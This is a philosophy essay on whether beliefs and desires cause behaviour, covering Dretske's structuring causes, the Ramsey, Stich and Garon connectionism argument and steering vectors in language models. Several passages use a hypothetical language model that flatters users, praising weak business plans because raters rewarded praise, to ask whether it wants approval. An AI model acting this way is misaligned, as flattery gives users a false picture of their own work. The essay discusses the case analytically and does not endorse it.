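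2. At first C doesn't make the rat press the lever. Sooner or later the rat happens to press it while the light is on, and food appears.
3. After enough food, C begins to cause lever-pressing. Dretske says that learning has recruited C. It recruited C, and not some other brain state, because C indicates the light.
4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, just as the strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer put it there for that purpose. A state with such a function can fail to perform it, so C can now be wrong. It has become a simple belief that the light is on.
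5. When the light comes on tomorrow, C's physical properties will trigger the movement of the rat's paw. But C will cause that movement, and not another one, because of what it indicates.

The engineer who put the strip in the thermostat already had beliefs and desires, so the thermostat can't show how a state could first come to mean something. The rat is a better example because learning connected C to its paw without anyone choosing which brain state to use.

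Dretske needed step 5 because of a problem about meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with his example of a coin in a vending machine. A coin is a quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but a perfect counterfeit would work as well, because the machine responds only to the coin's physical makeup. Likewise, what C means depends on its relation to a light outside the rat, but the nerve cells that move the paw respond only to what reaches them from other cells.

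Dretske accepted that meaning doesn't trigger anything, but he gave it a role in the rat similar to the role that the origin of coins plays in a vending machine. Manufacturers build the machines to accept objects with a certain makeup because nearly all such objects are quarters. The fact that a particular coin came from the mint doesn't help to release a can of lemonade today, but the fact that coins like it come from the mint helps to explain why the machine works as it does.

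### What makes an outcome a reward

The rat could not have learned from getting food if it had been indifferent to food. Dretske used this fact to say what a desire is. In some animals, an indicator tends to become linked to a movement when the movement brings about an outcome R while the indicator is active. Dretske identified a pure desire for R with this tendency. So the rat's desire for food is its tendency to learn to do whatever brings food.

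Dretske's account makes a desire a disposition that shows itself in learning, whereas Robert Stalnaker's makes it a disposition that shows itself in action. The woman who takes her umbrella has presumably found in the past that an umbrella kept her dry under dark clouds. For Dretske, her desire to stay dry made that outcome strengthen the link between seeing such clouds and reaching for the umbrella. Her desire is therefore part of the structuring cause of what she does this morning.

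If so, the desire and its physical basis needn't compete as they do in the exclusion argument, because they explain different things. The physical properties of the woman's brain explain why her arm moves when it does. Her desire helps to explain why brain states of that kind move her arm toward the umbrella rather than the light switch. Similarly, the cold explains why the heater came on at four in the morning, and the installer's work explains why cold turns it on at all.

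Philosophers call this a dual explanandum strategy (an explanandum is the thing to be explained). Some versions don't rely on history. People can hail a cab in many ways, and some philosophers hold that the physical properties of a woman's brain explain exactly how she did it, while her mental properties explain why her action counted as hailing a cab. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this view: her brain state produced a certain wave of the arm, and in the circumstances that wave was enough for hailing a cab, so the brain state seems to have produced the hailing as well.

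### Does the competition come back?

Kim raised a similar difficulty for Dretske. A neuroscientist who had observed the rat from the start could explain why C moves the rat's paw by describing how each connection in its brain changed after each piece of food. Following Kim, Ludwig argues that neuroscience can identify structuring causes as well as triggering ones. If so, C's meaning and the physical changes in the rat's brain compete after all, because both are supposed to explain why C causes the movement.

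The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Kim's objection as a dilemma. If behavior has a mental cause that can't be reduced to anything physical, then some physical events have causes outside the physical world. If it doesn't, the exclusion argument applies as before. Liu (2001), in *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*, also doubts that Dretske's distinction avoids the problem. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find none of the standard versions of the dual explanandum reply entirely successful. But they think Kim can keep his principle only by giving up his criticism of non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

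Dretske has a partial answer, because a record of changes in the rat's brain leaves out the light. Lockery and Stich point out that only one of two twin rats may have learned to press the lever in response to the light. A complete account of the steps from stimulus to movement wouldn't explain this difference. We would also have to know what had happened to each rat. Kim could reply that the light, the lever and the food are physical too, and add them to the neuroscientist's account. But this longer account would include the fact that C regularly occurred when the light was on, which is more or less what it is for C to indicate the light. So C's indicating the light is one of the physical facts and doesn't have to compete with them.

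Accepting this answer means giving up the idea of a mental cause that works separately from physical ones, but Dretske may not have needed that idea. According to Ludwig, Dretske later acknowledged that his book had not clearly distinguished the exclusion problem from the problem about meaning, and agreed that his account should mainly address the second. It remains to be settled whether C's meaning explains anything, and not just the fact that C indicated the light.

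### Whether meaning comes too late

On Dretske's account, C doesn't mean that the light is on until learning has recruited it to move the paw. Ludwig objects that C already moves the paw by then, so its meaning can't explain how C came to move it. The explanation is that C indicated the light during training, before it meant anything.

We can see the problem by putting Dretske's definition of meaning into his explanation. He says that C causes the movement because it means that the light is on. He defines C's meaning this as C's having come to cause a movement because it indicated the light. So C causes the movement because it has come to cause a movement because it indicated the light. This is like saying that a vase broke because it broke because someone dropped it. Dropping the vase broke it, but the fact that this is the right explanation did not. Dretske could give up the requirement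 that C be recruited and say that C means whatever it used to indicate. Then almost everything would mean something, since almost everything has indicated something.

Dretske replied to an earlier version of Ludwig's paper that C's meaning is a pointer to the facts that were the causes. Ludwig answers that we could then mention those facts directly. Usually we can't, because we don't know what a friend's brain states indicated while she was learning. When we say she took her umbrella because she thought it was raining, we convey that some state of hers has a suitable history, even if we don't know the details. But Ludwig is right that a pointer is not a cause. This reply puts Dretske close to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who thought mental properties could help to explain behavior without producing it.

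Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that if meanings are structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish between meanings much more finely than people ordinarily do. They say that even these fine-grained meanings are worse candidates than facts about information, such as the fact that C indicated the light. They then argue that the real structuring causes are facts about which things occurred together, rather than facts about information.

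The rat helps show why somemight say this. Whether C indicates the light depends on how reliably the two occur together, but the rat learned from particular occasions on which C, the light, a lever press and food all occurred. Suppose C also tends to occur when a telephone rings, but no telephone rang during training. C would then have been a poor indicator of the light, but learning would still have recruited it.

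Even if indication were the structuring cause, C would indicate many things, and it is hard to say which of them C means. Lockery and Stich discuss a bird that has eaten several monarch butterflies and found most of them disgusting. It has also eaten a harmless monarch and a viceroy, a harmless species that looks like a monarch. Seeing any of these butterflies produces the same state in the bird, and that state now makes the bird avoid them.

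Lockery and Stich argue that, by Dretske's reasoning, the bird's state represents only the disgusting monarchs, since those taught the bird to avoid butterflies that look like this. But if a rat got food only some of the times it pressed the lever with the light on, its state would, by the same reasoning, represent only the flashes that came with food, even though the rat can't tell them from the others. If we say instead that a state represents everything that sets it off, the bird never counts as mistaking a viceroy for a monarch. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske found a useful way to explain what animals do but a poor model of human belief.

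Similarly, the taste of food and a full stomach both followed the rat's presses, so we can't tell from its training which one it desired. On Dretske's account, an experimenter could in principle find out by testing whether the rat would learn a new movement for the taste alone.

### Wanting the desire to act now

When we say that a woman took her umbrella this morning because she wanted to stay dry, we usually mean that her desire had an effect this morning. Dretske says it played its role long ago, when she learned to take umbrellas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main objections to his view, and Ludwig adds that people who ask for someone's reasons are not asking about that person's distant past.

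Dretske can still say that her arm moved this morning because a particular state became active, and he can tell that state apart from others she has learned to act on. In Davidson's example, a man who is fond of his aunt and also wants her house may have visited her out of fondness alone. Dretske could say that the state connected with fondness triggered the visit and the one connected with wanting the house did not. But he could explain why that state moved the man that day only by citing its physical properties.

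Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, tries to give meaning a role on each occasion. Dretske didn't reduce behavior to bodily movement, and Figdor argues that we can extend this non-reductive view to mental states themselves. What a state means could then help produce a particular movement, which is much closer to what people intend when they cite a desire. But the state's physical properties are also present on each occasion and seem sufficient for the movement. The exclusion argument therefore applies again, because Figdor gives up the separation in time between meaning and movement that Dretske used to avoid it.

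Ludwig also points out that people constantly do things they have never learned to do. If you insult him, his belief that you insulted him may have no effect if he is timid, but if he has a temper, it may lead him to insult you back, hit you or plan to embarrass you in public. Dretske can explain why a state produces the movement for which learning recruited it, but the same state can later produce different movements. The woman who wants to stay dry may find her umbrella broken and, for the first time, hold a newspaper over her head. Her desire to stay dry explains why she does this, but her past success with umbrellas doesn't.

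Dretske could answer this objection by saying that learning recruits a state for a role, so that what the state causes depends on which other states are present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could do this, because an animal learns from what reaches its senses, such as the taste of food, while the role of a belief depends on what it is about, which may be far away. This is a serious problem for a theory of desire. If the state's effects didn't depend on other states in this way, we would have no reason to attribute a desire to the woman rather than just a habit of taking umbrellas.

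### A person five minutes old

Ludwig asks us to imagine being convinced that a man came into existence five minutes ago. If he opened a window, we would still say that he did it because he wanted fresh air. But no learning had recruited his brain states, so on Dretske's account this explanation would be false. The case seems especially clear if you imagine discovering that you yourself came into existence five minutes ago.

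Some philosophers would reply that a person needs a suitable history of contact with the world to have any beliefs or desires. Ludwig answers that the man could be thirty years old and have plenty of contact with the world, as long as learning had not recruited his states to cause movements. We can easily explain such a man's actions, which Ludwig also takes as evidence that having reasons doesn't require that kind of history. It is some evidence, but we might find the explanation easy only because everyone we have met has such a history.

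In other words, the worry is that the present structure makes the past irrelevant. If someone else had connected Ludwig's thermostat in the same way for different reasons, the heater would still have come on last night. Given the connections, the installer's reasons make no further difference. Likewise, given the present structure of a person's brain, whatever taught them to carry umbrellas makes no further difference to what they do.

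The past may still have been a cause, though. When someone pushes the first domino in a row, the push causes the tenth to fall by way of the others, even though the tenth would fall the same way whatever had knocked the ninth against it. A history can likewise cause behavior through the structure it leaves behind. A duplicate with the same structure shows only that something else could have produced the same behavior. Even the five-minute-old man has a structuring cause, which is whatever put him together, though it had nothing to do with what his states mean.

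The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the worry that applies even while someone is learning. Her brain cells respond only to nearby physical conditions at every moment, so what her states indicate about distant things seems to have no effect. Dretske could reply that learning would not have recruited those states if they had indicated something else. His account would then depend on a theory that explains causal relevance in terms of what would have happened if things had been different.

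The duplicate causes no such trouble for someone who thinks desires are dispositions to act. If the five-minute-old man is disposed to do whatever he believes will get him fresh air, he wants fresh air, wherever the disposition came from. But a dispositional theorist who says this can't use the man's past to give his desire a causal role, and so must answer the exclusion argument another way.

### Training, weights and prompts

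An electrician makes a new connection between a thermostat and a heater, but learning usually strengthens a connection that already exists. Lockery and Stich give the example of *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters activated a nerve cell that responds to touch on the siphon and shocked the slug's tail at the same time. Afterward the slug responded more strongly to activity in that cell, but not to activity in a similar cell that had not been paired with the shock. Lockery and Stich argue that this is no objection to Dretske, because what matters to him is why learning strengthened that connection and not another.

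Training a neural network also changes the strength of connections that already exist. Suppose that during a language model's training, the people who rated its replies preferred praise to candid criticism, and that this is why it now praises weak business plans. We can then compare it with the thermostat and the rat:

| System | Structuring cause | Resulting structure | Triggering cause | Response |
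|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Someone connects it to the heater | Wiring | The temperature drops | The heater comes on |
| Rat | Pressing the lever brings food when the light is on | Stronger connections in its brain | The light comes on | The rat presses the lever |
| Language model | Training makes highly rated replies more likely | Weights | A user describes a weak plan | The model praises it |

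Saying that the weights caused the praise is compatible with saying that the model flatters users because raters liked flattery. The first claim is about the structure that training produced, and the second is about how the model came to have that structure. The praise appeared at this moment because the user sent a message, which neither claim mentions. Researchers can test claims about the structuring cause by training copies of a network differently, which nobody could do with a person's whole upbringing.

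A prompt can also be a structuring cause. If a user asks for encouragement at the start of a conversation and describes her plan ten minutes later, the description triggers the model's praise. But her earlier request helped dispose the model to respond to such a description with praise, without changing its weights.

The problem of the duplicate also arises for networks. A company may run copies of one trained model on thousands of machines, and no copy has gone through training. But each has its weights because the original was trained, so the training is still a structuring cause of what the copies do. The five-minute-old man corresponds to a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained network. It would flatter users as often as the trained network does, although no rater had ever rewarded it.

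We still don't know where the model's desire is, if it has one. According to Dretske, a pure desire for an outcome is a tendency to learn whatever brings that outcome about. During training, behavior that earned high ratings became more likely because a separate program adjusted the model's weights. Once the developers stopped running that program, high ratings no longer changed the weights. The rat's tendency to learn from food is in the rat itself, but the finished model seems to lack the corresponding tendency, unless it can still learn from approval within a single conversation, for example by doing more of whatever the user has thanked it for.

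On Stalnaker's account, the finished model could want approval even if it never learned anything again, as long as it was disposed to seek approval. We can't tell from its training whether it has this disposition. Praising people, pleasing them and getting high ratings may have gone together throughout training, much as looking a certain way and being a foul-tasting monarch went together in most of the butterflies the bird ate. Such training could have left the model with a wish for approval or only a habit of praising people, and the user's message could have triggered the same reply in either case.

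## A network that stores sixteen propositions: can one state act while another stays idle

Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, and she believes he is at the office. Either desire could have caused her to go there this morning. Perhaps she went only to talk to her assistant, and her desire to send e-mail did nothing, although it might have caused her to go if she hadn't wanted to see him. Or perhaps she went for the e-mail, or for both. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used this case in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* to illustrate that most people assume there is a fact about which desire caused her to go, even if Alice herself doesn't know it.

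Donald Davidson had used a similar case, the man who visits his aunt, to argue that reasons are causes. Ramsey and colleagues reasoned that if one of Alice's desires can act while the other stays idle, the two must be separate inside her in some way. They called such states functionally discrete, and they thought that people treat beliefs in the same way. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. So common sense assumes that a belief or desire can be gained, lost, active or idle independently of the others. Ramsey and colleagues argued that one kind of neural network has no functionally discrete states.

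The language model that praises a weak business plan could be in Alice's position. Suppose it wants users' approval and also wants users to be cheerful. Both desires favor praising the plan. If the model's stored states are not functionally discrete, there may be no fact about which desire produced the praise.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, that classified sentences about animals as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence in 16 binary digits, with eight for the animal and eight for the rest of the sentence. "Dogs" was 11000011, for example, and "have fur" was 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills," and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills." They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for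 every false one.

A network of this shape has 64 connections from the input units to the hidden units and four more to the output unit. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a number it adds to its total. So everything Network A learned about animals is in 73 numbers.

The network also correctly classified some sentences that were not in its training, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. We might ask which of the sixteen stored sentences it used to classify "Cats have legs." It had learned that dogs have legs and that cats have fleas, and the code for "Cats have fleas" differs from the code for "Cats have legs" in only two digits. If a computer program stored each sentence as a separate entry, we could check which entries it had looked up. In Network A, each weight helps to store many sentences, and many weights contribute to every answer. Ramsey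 and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence played a causal role.

They then trained Network B in the same way, but added a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs." A program that stored each sentence as a separate entry would have needed only one more entry. But B's weights differed from A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to fish having eggs. Some of the differences may have had nothing to do with eggs, because networks that start with different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same sentences. It would have been more informative to continue training Network A on the extra sentence and see what changed.

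Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no stored sentence in such a network is functionally discrete, and that networks storing the same sentence need not share any property that could appear in a scientific law. Psychologists assume that people who hear that a policeman arrested a hippie will probably remember it, and they treat those who do as a natural group. But the networks that store "Dogs have fur" are, in terms of their weights, "a chaotically disjunctive set."

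Ramsey and colleagues gave little support for the second conclusion. The four-weight robots that approach water share a simple property, since all their weights are positive. Nobody has found an equally simple property shared by all networks that store "Dogs have fur," but comparing a few lists of weights can't show that there isn't one. Researchers have since found activation patterns that separately trained language models share. And if two networks that store "Dogs have fur" use the same code for sentences, they share at least the disposition to give an output above 0.9 when given the code for that sentence. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions would expect them to have this in common and not much else. William Ramsey later moved toward his critics on this point and revised what the three of them had said.

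They claimed that if the best psychological theory of memory turned out to be a network like Network A, we should conclude that there are no beliefs or desires, just as chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. They did not claim that human memory actually works this way. Some critics replied that such networks could never learn more than a few sentences. Others pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Language models have made both objections out of date. They store an enormous number of facts, and if a user mentions where the keys are, a model can use that information at once without any change to its weights.

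Ramsey and colleagues also required that the network be a theory of psychology, not just of the machinery it runs on. A language model's network is the system whose desires we are asking about, not a theory of anything. Someone could still say that its weights are only machinery and its desires are higher-level states, but they would then have to explain how one of those states could be active without the others.

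### If the stored states are dispositions

When Network A processes "Dogs have fur," its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Other sentences produce different values. Several critics suggested that the network's belief that dogs have fur is this activation pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that activation patterns don't last as beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things you weren't thinking about. Network A has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while processing that sentence.

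Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested a repair, which was something like identifying the belief with the disposition to produce the pattern rather than with the pattern itself. Network A has this disposition even while it processes a sentence about fish. On this view, the disposition is a standing belief and the pattern is an occurrent one.

Ramsey and colleagues agreed that these dispositions last, but objected that one can't be active while another is idle. To show why this matters, they described Inspector Clouseau questioning a butler, who says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may also have reached the conclusion some time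 ago and only be reporting it now.

Suppose Clouseau's beliefs are dispositions of a network like Network A. When the network receives one sentence, it produces one activation pattern, but it is also disposed to produce other patterns if it receives other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make sense of the claim that one of these other dispositions helped produce the first pattern, or of the claim that it didn't. They called the dispositions "functionally inseparable." If they are right, we can't say that the network used its belief about the train on one occasion and its belief about the hotel on another.

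The argument is a serious problem for the dispositional theory of desire, but part of it is hasty, because two dispositions can have the same basis without always manifesting together. A bread knife can cut bread and rope, and both dispositions depend on the same sharp edge. When someone slices a loaf, they use that edge, but the knife's disposition to cut rope is idle. Similarly, when Network A classifies a sentence about dogs, its disposition to classify a sentence about fish is idle, even though all the weights that underlie that disposition are in use.

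The knife example does not settle Alice's case, because the circumstances that would prompt either desire were present. She is more like a man with allergies to cats and to grass pollen who sneezes in a room with a cat and an open window in June. Either allergen could have made him sneeze, but there can be a fact about which one did, because his immune system has different antibodies for the two and perhaps only one kind reacted. A dispositional theorist can say something similar about Alice if each desire leads her to the office through a different process in her brain. If the processes are exactly the same, it is hard to see what could make it true that she went only to talk to her assistant.

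So a dispositional theorist can say that Alice wants both things without assuming that her desires are functionally discrete. She only has to be disposed to do what she believes will get her e-mail sent, and also disposed to do what she believes will let her talk to her assistant. The theory needs something more only when we ask which desire she acted on.

Network A is too simple to show whether more is possible, because it takes in one sentence and gives out one number, so it can't reason from one belief to another as Clouseau does. A larger network could go through several steps. On the way to concluding that the butler is lying, it might produce the pattern for "The train is out of service" but never the one for "The hotel is closed." Its standing belief about the train would then have been active and its belief about the hotel idle, even if both depended on the same weights. In *Folk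 Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) makes the related suggestion that a network's learning history and connection strengths could explain its standing beliefs, while its current activations explain the beliefs that are causing behavior at the moment. She sees no reason to insist, as Ramsey and colleagues seem to, on a single account of both.

### Can a state be both distributed and discrete?

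In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) said that the argument depended on the false assumption that if the units and connections that encode one item are active, everything else they encode is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single item.

Ramsey answered that no part of their network was both causally discrete and truly distributed. It is fair to require both, because if a network keeps one item in one place and spreads the others around, we learn nothing about the others from being able to delete the first.

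The term "truly distributed" is ambiguous. If it means that nobody could separate the stored items in any way, then no distributed network could have functionally discrete states, and no experiment would be needed to show it. If it means only that each weight or unit helps to store several items, then we have to examine a network to find out whether its states are discrete. Ramsey and colleagues needed the second meaning, because they presented their claim as a discovery about a kind of network that people were building.

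Gaining or losing a state is different from having a state that is active or idle. If someone successfully retrained Network A on the same sixteen sentences, but with "Dogs have fur" now marked as false, the network would change its answer to that sentence and keep its other fifteen answers, although many of its weights would have moved. It would have lost one disposition without having stored it separately from the others. So a distributed network could forget one thing, as Henry did when he forgot about his keys. Even Henry must have forgotten a few related things, since Egan notes that a man who forgets he has unplugged the phone also stops believing that nobody can call him. But the network's ability to lose one disposition doesn't show that it could act on one desire while another stayed idle.

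### Whether she would have gone anyway

Andy Clark proposed that we can tell which belief or desire was active, without looking for separate parts, by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. He wouldn't have called if he hadn't believed that there had been a crash, but he would still have called if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So his belief about the crash caused the call and his belief about cats didn't, however his brain stores them.

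In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied by returning to Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion by thinking about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. If he hadn't had the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's proposal would then imply that his belief about the train didn't cause his conclusion, when in fact it did. Stich points out that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that support a conclusion, or several desires that an action would satisfy.

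Alice's case raises the same difficulty. If she had not wanted to talk to her assistant, she might still have gone to the office to send e-mail. Her desire to talk to him therefore also fails List and Menzies's test for what makes a difference, even if it was the only desire that moved her.

We might do better to ask what would have led her to the office. If her desire to send e-mail was idle, removing it would not have changed the thoughts that led her there, whereas removing her desire to see her assistant would have changed them, even if she had still gone. This test is promising, but to apply it to a network, we would have to remove one desire without disturbing the other and distinguish the two series of internal steps. Ramsey and colleagues thought neither was possible in a network like theirs.

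We ordinarily judge why Alice went to the office by what she does next. If she goes straight to her assistant's desk and leaves without turning on her computer, she probably didn't come to send e-mail. A dispositional theorist might go further and say that acting on one desire rather than the other just is behaving as that desire would lead us to expect. On this view, if Alice's car broke down on the way, the desire she was acting on would depend on what she was disposed to do on arriving. But once at the office, she might have been disposed to do both things, even though only one of the desires had made her go. So this proposal doesn't seem to capture everything we mean when we ask why she went.

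### How much common sense takes for granted

Egan thinks the argument fails even if a network's stored items have no separate roles that an engineer could describe. In her view, common sense treats desires as inner causes of behavior but implies nothing about how the brain, or anything else, realizes them. Children can attribute beliefs and desires quite well by age six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have opinions about whether such states are discrete structures. The same seems to be true of most adults.

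Egan doesn't think behavior alone is enough for having desires. Suppose Martian scientists move a robot's limbs and produce its speech by remote control, so that it behaves just like a person. The robot may have no desires, since its own inner states don't cause its behavior. If most people turned out to be such robots, common-sense psychology would be false. Egan thinks only something about as far-fetched as this would clearly refute it.

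Her evidence about children shows less than she wants. A child who says that the key is in the second drawer may know nothing about furniture, but what she says is false if the desk has only one drawer. Likewise, people who say that Alice went to see her assistant and not to send e-mail may have no opinions about how minds are built, but what they say could still be true of only some kinds of mind.

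Egan also replies that states can be functionally discrete at one level of description without being discrete at the level below. Geneticists can say that the gene for sickle cell anemia causes the disease, she argues, even if the chemical structure that realizes the gene has no special importance in biochemistry. The example is awkward, because biochemists had known for decades exactly which change in the gene causes the disease. But her general point is correct. A desire need not correspond to anything an engineer would pick out when looking at the weights.

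Even so, something in the network must differ between a morning when Alice goes for the e-mail and a morning when she goes to see her assistant. If the two mornings could be alike in every weight and activation, then which desire she acted on would depend on nothing in her. The difference may be spread over thousands of units and be very hard to describe. Requiring only that there be some difference is weaker than the requirement Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, and Network A doesn't show that distributed networks fail to meet this weaker requirement.

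Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether we should expect there to be facts about which stored states caused an action. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he gives the example of Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three bottles, and that there is some cheap beer in the usual place. If a description of her belief can vary in nine ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion versions of it, and she would probably agree with all of them. If each is a separate representation in her mind, there must be a fact about exactly which of them caused her to go to the kitchen, whether it was one, 37, or 814,406 of them. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification.

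He thinks it is a problem only for people who believe in separate stored representations. If someone said that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to scan her brain and conclude that she had really acted on a belief about Lucky Lager in the door. Defenders of representations who say she has a single detailed map of the fridge would still have to say which parts of it she used, since she can't have attended to the whole map at once. On a dispositional theory, she has one complicated pattern of dispositions, which we can describe more or less precisely. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares beliefs to personality traits. A person is extraverted if she is disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever structure in her brain is responsible.

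This is a good reason not to demand an exact answer every time we ask what someone acted on. But Cynthia's beliefs are nearly the same, whereas Alice's desires are quite different and would take her to different desks. We can accept that there is no fact about whether Cynthia relied on "beer" or "Lucky Lager" and still think there is one about Alice. The comparison with personality traits doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a generous but vain man pays for a hospital wing with his name on it. People may argue about whether he did it from generosity or vanity, and few would think there was no fact to argue about. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether dispositions cause behavior, and doesn't try to settle such questions by saying that they do.

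The same distinction applies to the flattering model. It would be pointless to ask whether it praised the plan because it wanted the user's approval or because it wanted the user to think well of the model. Wanting the user's approval differs more from wanting the user to be cheerful, because the two desires sometimes favor different replies.

Even if Ramsey and colleagues are right about such networks, it might not follow that the networks have no desires. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about a great deal, but the planets they described existed. Stich himself came to doubt that we could conclude there are no desires even if common sense says many false things about them. We would need to know how wrong a theory can be about something while still being about it, and he suspected that there is often no definite answer. So we might keep the claim that the model wants approval and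 give up only the claim that this desire, and not another, produced its reply.

### One cause behind many responses

Alice's case raises the question of whether two desires are separate, but we can also ask whether what looks like one desire is really one. Martin Davies proposed a test for this, which he applied to concepts and beliefs. Suppose a woman learns that Oscar is a bachelor and concludes that he is unmarried. Later she makes the same inference about Elmer. Davies thought that both inferences must come from a single capacity, her grasp of what a bachelor is. According to Egan, he took this to mean that one mechanism in her must explain every inference that fits the pattern. Sharing some component is not enough. Davies called this requirement causal systematicity.

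The robot with four weights doesn't meet this requirement, because it uses different weights to reach water on the left and water on the right. A robot that used one hidden unit for both sides would come closer to meeting it.

Davies thought that distributed networks also failed the test. Paul Smolensky, a leading defender of such networks, had said that a network may represent coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar by patterns that resemble one another but have no identical part. No single state would then be active whenever the network processes something about coffee. Davies concluded that if our brains are networks of this kind, we are not really believers. Egan replies, as she did to Ramsey and colleagues, that common sense includes no view of what grasping a concept involves.

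Davies had used the same requirement to define tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even if they can't put it into words, as most speakers' knowledge of grammar does. A system has tacit knowledge in his sense only if we can describe its states in terms of what they mean, those states have a structure that the system's processing depends on, and the processing is causally systematic. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues against Davies that language models can have such knowledge because features of their design allow them to meet all three conditions.

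Suppose a model tells one user that Paris is the capital of France, and tells another, who is planning a trip to the French capital, to visit the Louvre. Training might have given it a separate association for each reply. But if a single state contributes to both, changing that state should change both replies. Anyone who tests this has to make sure that the change works by altering what the model has stored about Paris, not by disrupting the model in some other way. Budding says in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, a report from her university's news site, Cursor, that one could write a whole dissertation on how to do this. She also accepts that tacit knowledge is a limited kind of knowledge.

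Davies's test wasn't designed for desires, but it is relevant if a model has several separate habits that together look like a wish for approval. On the dispositional theory, these habits would still amount to a desire as long as the pattern extended to enough situations. The model would fail Davies's test, though, because its replies would have no common cause. If one mechanism produced all the replies, we would have a better reason to say that the wish for approval is a cause and not just a summary of what the model does.

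Even then, we might not be able to say which of two desires the model had acted on. The same mechanism might cause both its efforts to win approval and its efforts to cheer people up, and might never be active as one desire while idle as the other.

### A hidden encoding

Ramsey and colleagues considered the possibility that networks do store items separately, in a way nobody had noticed. They compared this with a computer running a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory. Someone who looked at the memory would find it hard to locate the sentence, but someone who understood the system could erase it and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no argument to rule out a hidden encoding like this in networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They thought it was up to their critics to show that it was likely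 and not merely possible.

A very small example shows what such an encoding could look like. Suppose that two units in a network together represent which of Alice's desires is active, and that their activations can be negative. Her desire to send e-mail adds 1 to both units. Her desire to see her assistant adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second:

| Active desire | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
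|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To send e-mail | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| To see her assistant | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each unit helps to represent both desires, so the encoding is distributed. Unit 1 is at 1 when either desire is active alone, and unit 2 is at 0 when both are active or neither is, so we can't identify the active desires from either of these values alone. But the sum of the two units depends only on the desire to send e-mail, and the difference depends only on the desire to see her assistant, so later parts of the network could respond to either desire separately. When both desires are active, subtracting 1 from each unit would switch off the desire to send e-mail and leave the desire to see her assistant unchanged.

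These are occurrent desires, since they exist only while the units are active. The standing desires that produce them could still share every weight. A standing desire would count as idle on a given morning if it didn't add its pattern to the two units, even though the weights that store it were in use for something else. Ramsey and colleagues had little reason to look for patterns that combine in this way, because Network A had only four hidden units and gave single answers, but researchers have since found such patterns in large language models.

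## Editing activations in trained networks: what changes when a state is added or removed

In the two-unit example, subtracting 1 from each unit switched off Alice's desire to send e-mail and left her desire to see her assistant unchanged. We knew what to subtract because we had made up the encoding. Researchers who study a trained network have to find the pattern first. In a method called steering, they can then add a candidate pattern to the network's activations, or subtract it, while the network runs and see whether the network behaves differently.

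### Finding a direction

We can treat the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A pattern of changes to them is then a direction in that space. The usual way to find and use one has four steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in the state of interest and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the network on every prompt and record its activations at one layer and one point in the text.
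3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector.
4. On a new prompt, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer.

In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. It processes the question twice, once followed by the letter of the short-sighted answer and once by the letter of the patient answer. The difference between its activations at those two letters, taken over 250 such questions, should capture how the model represents short-sightedness.

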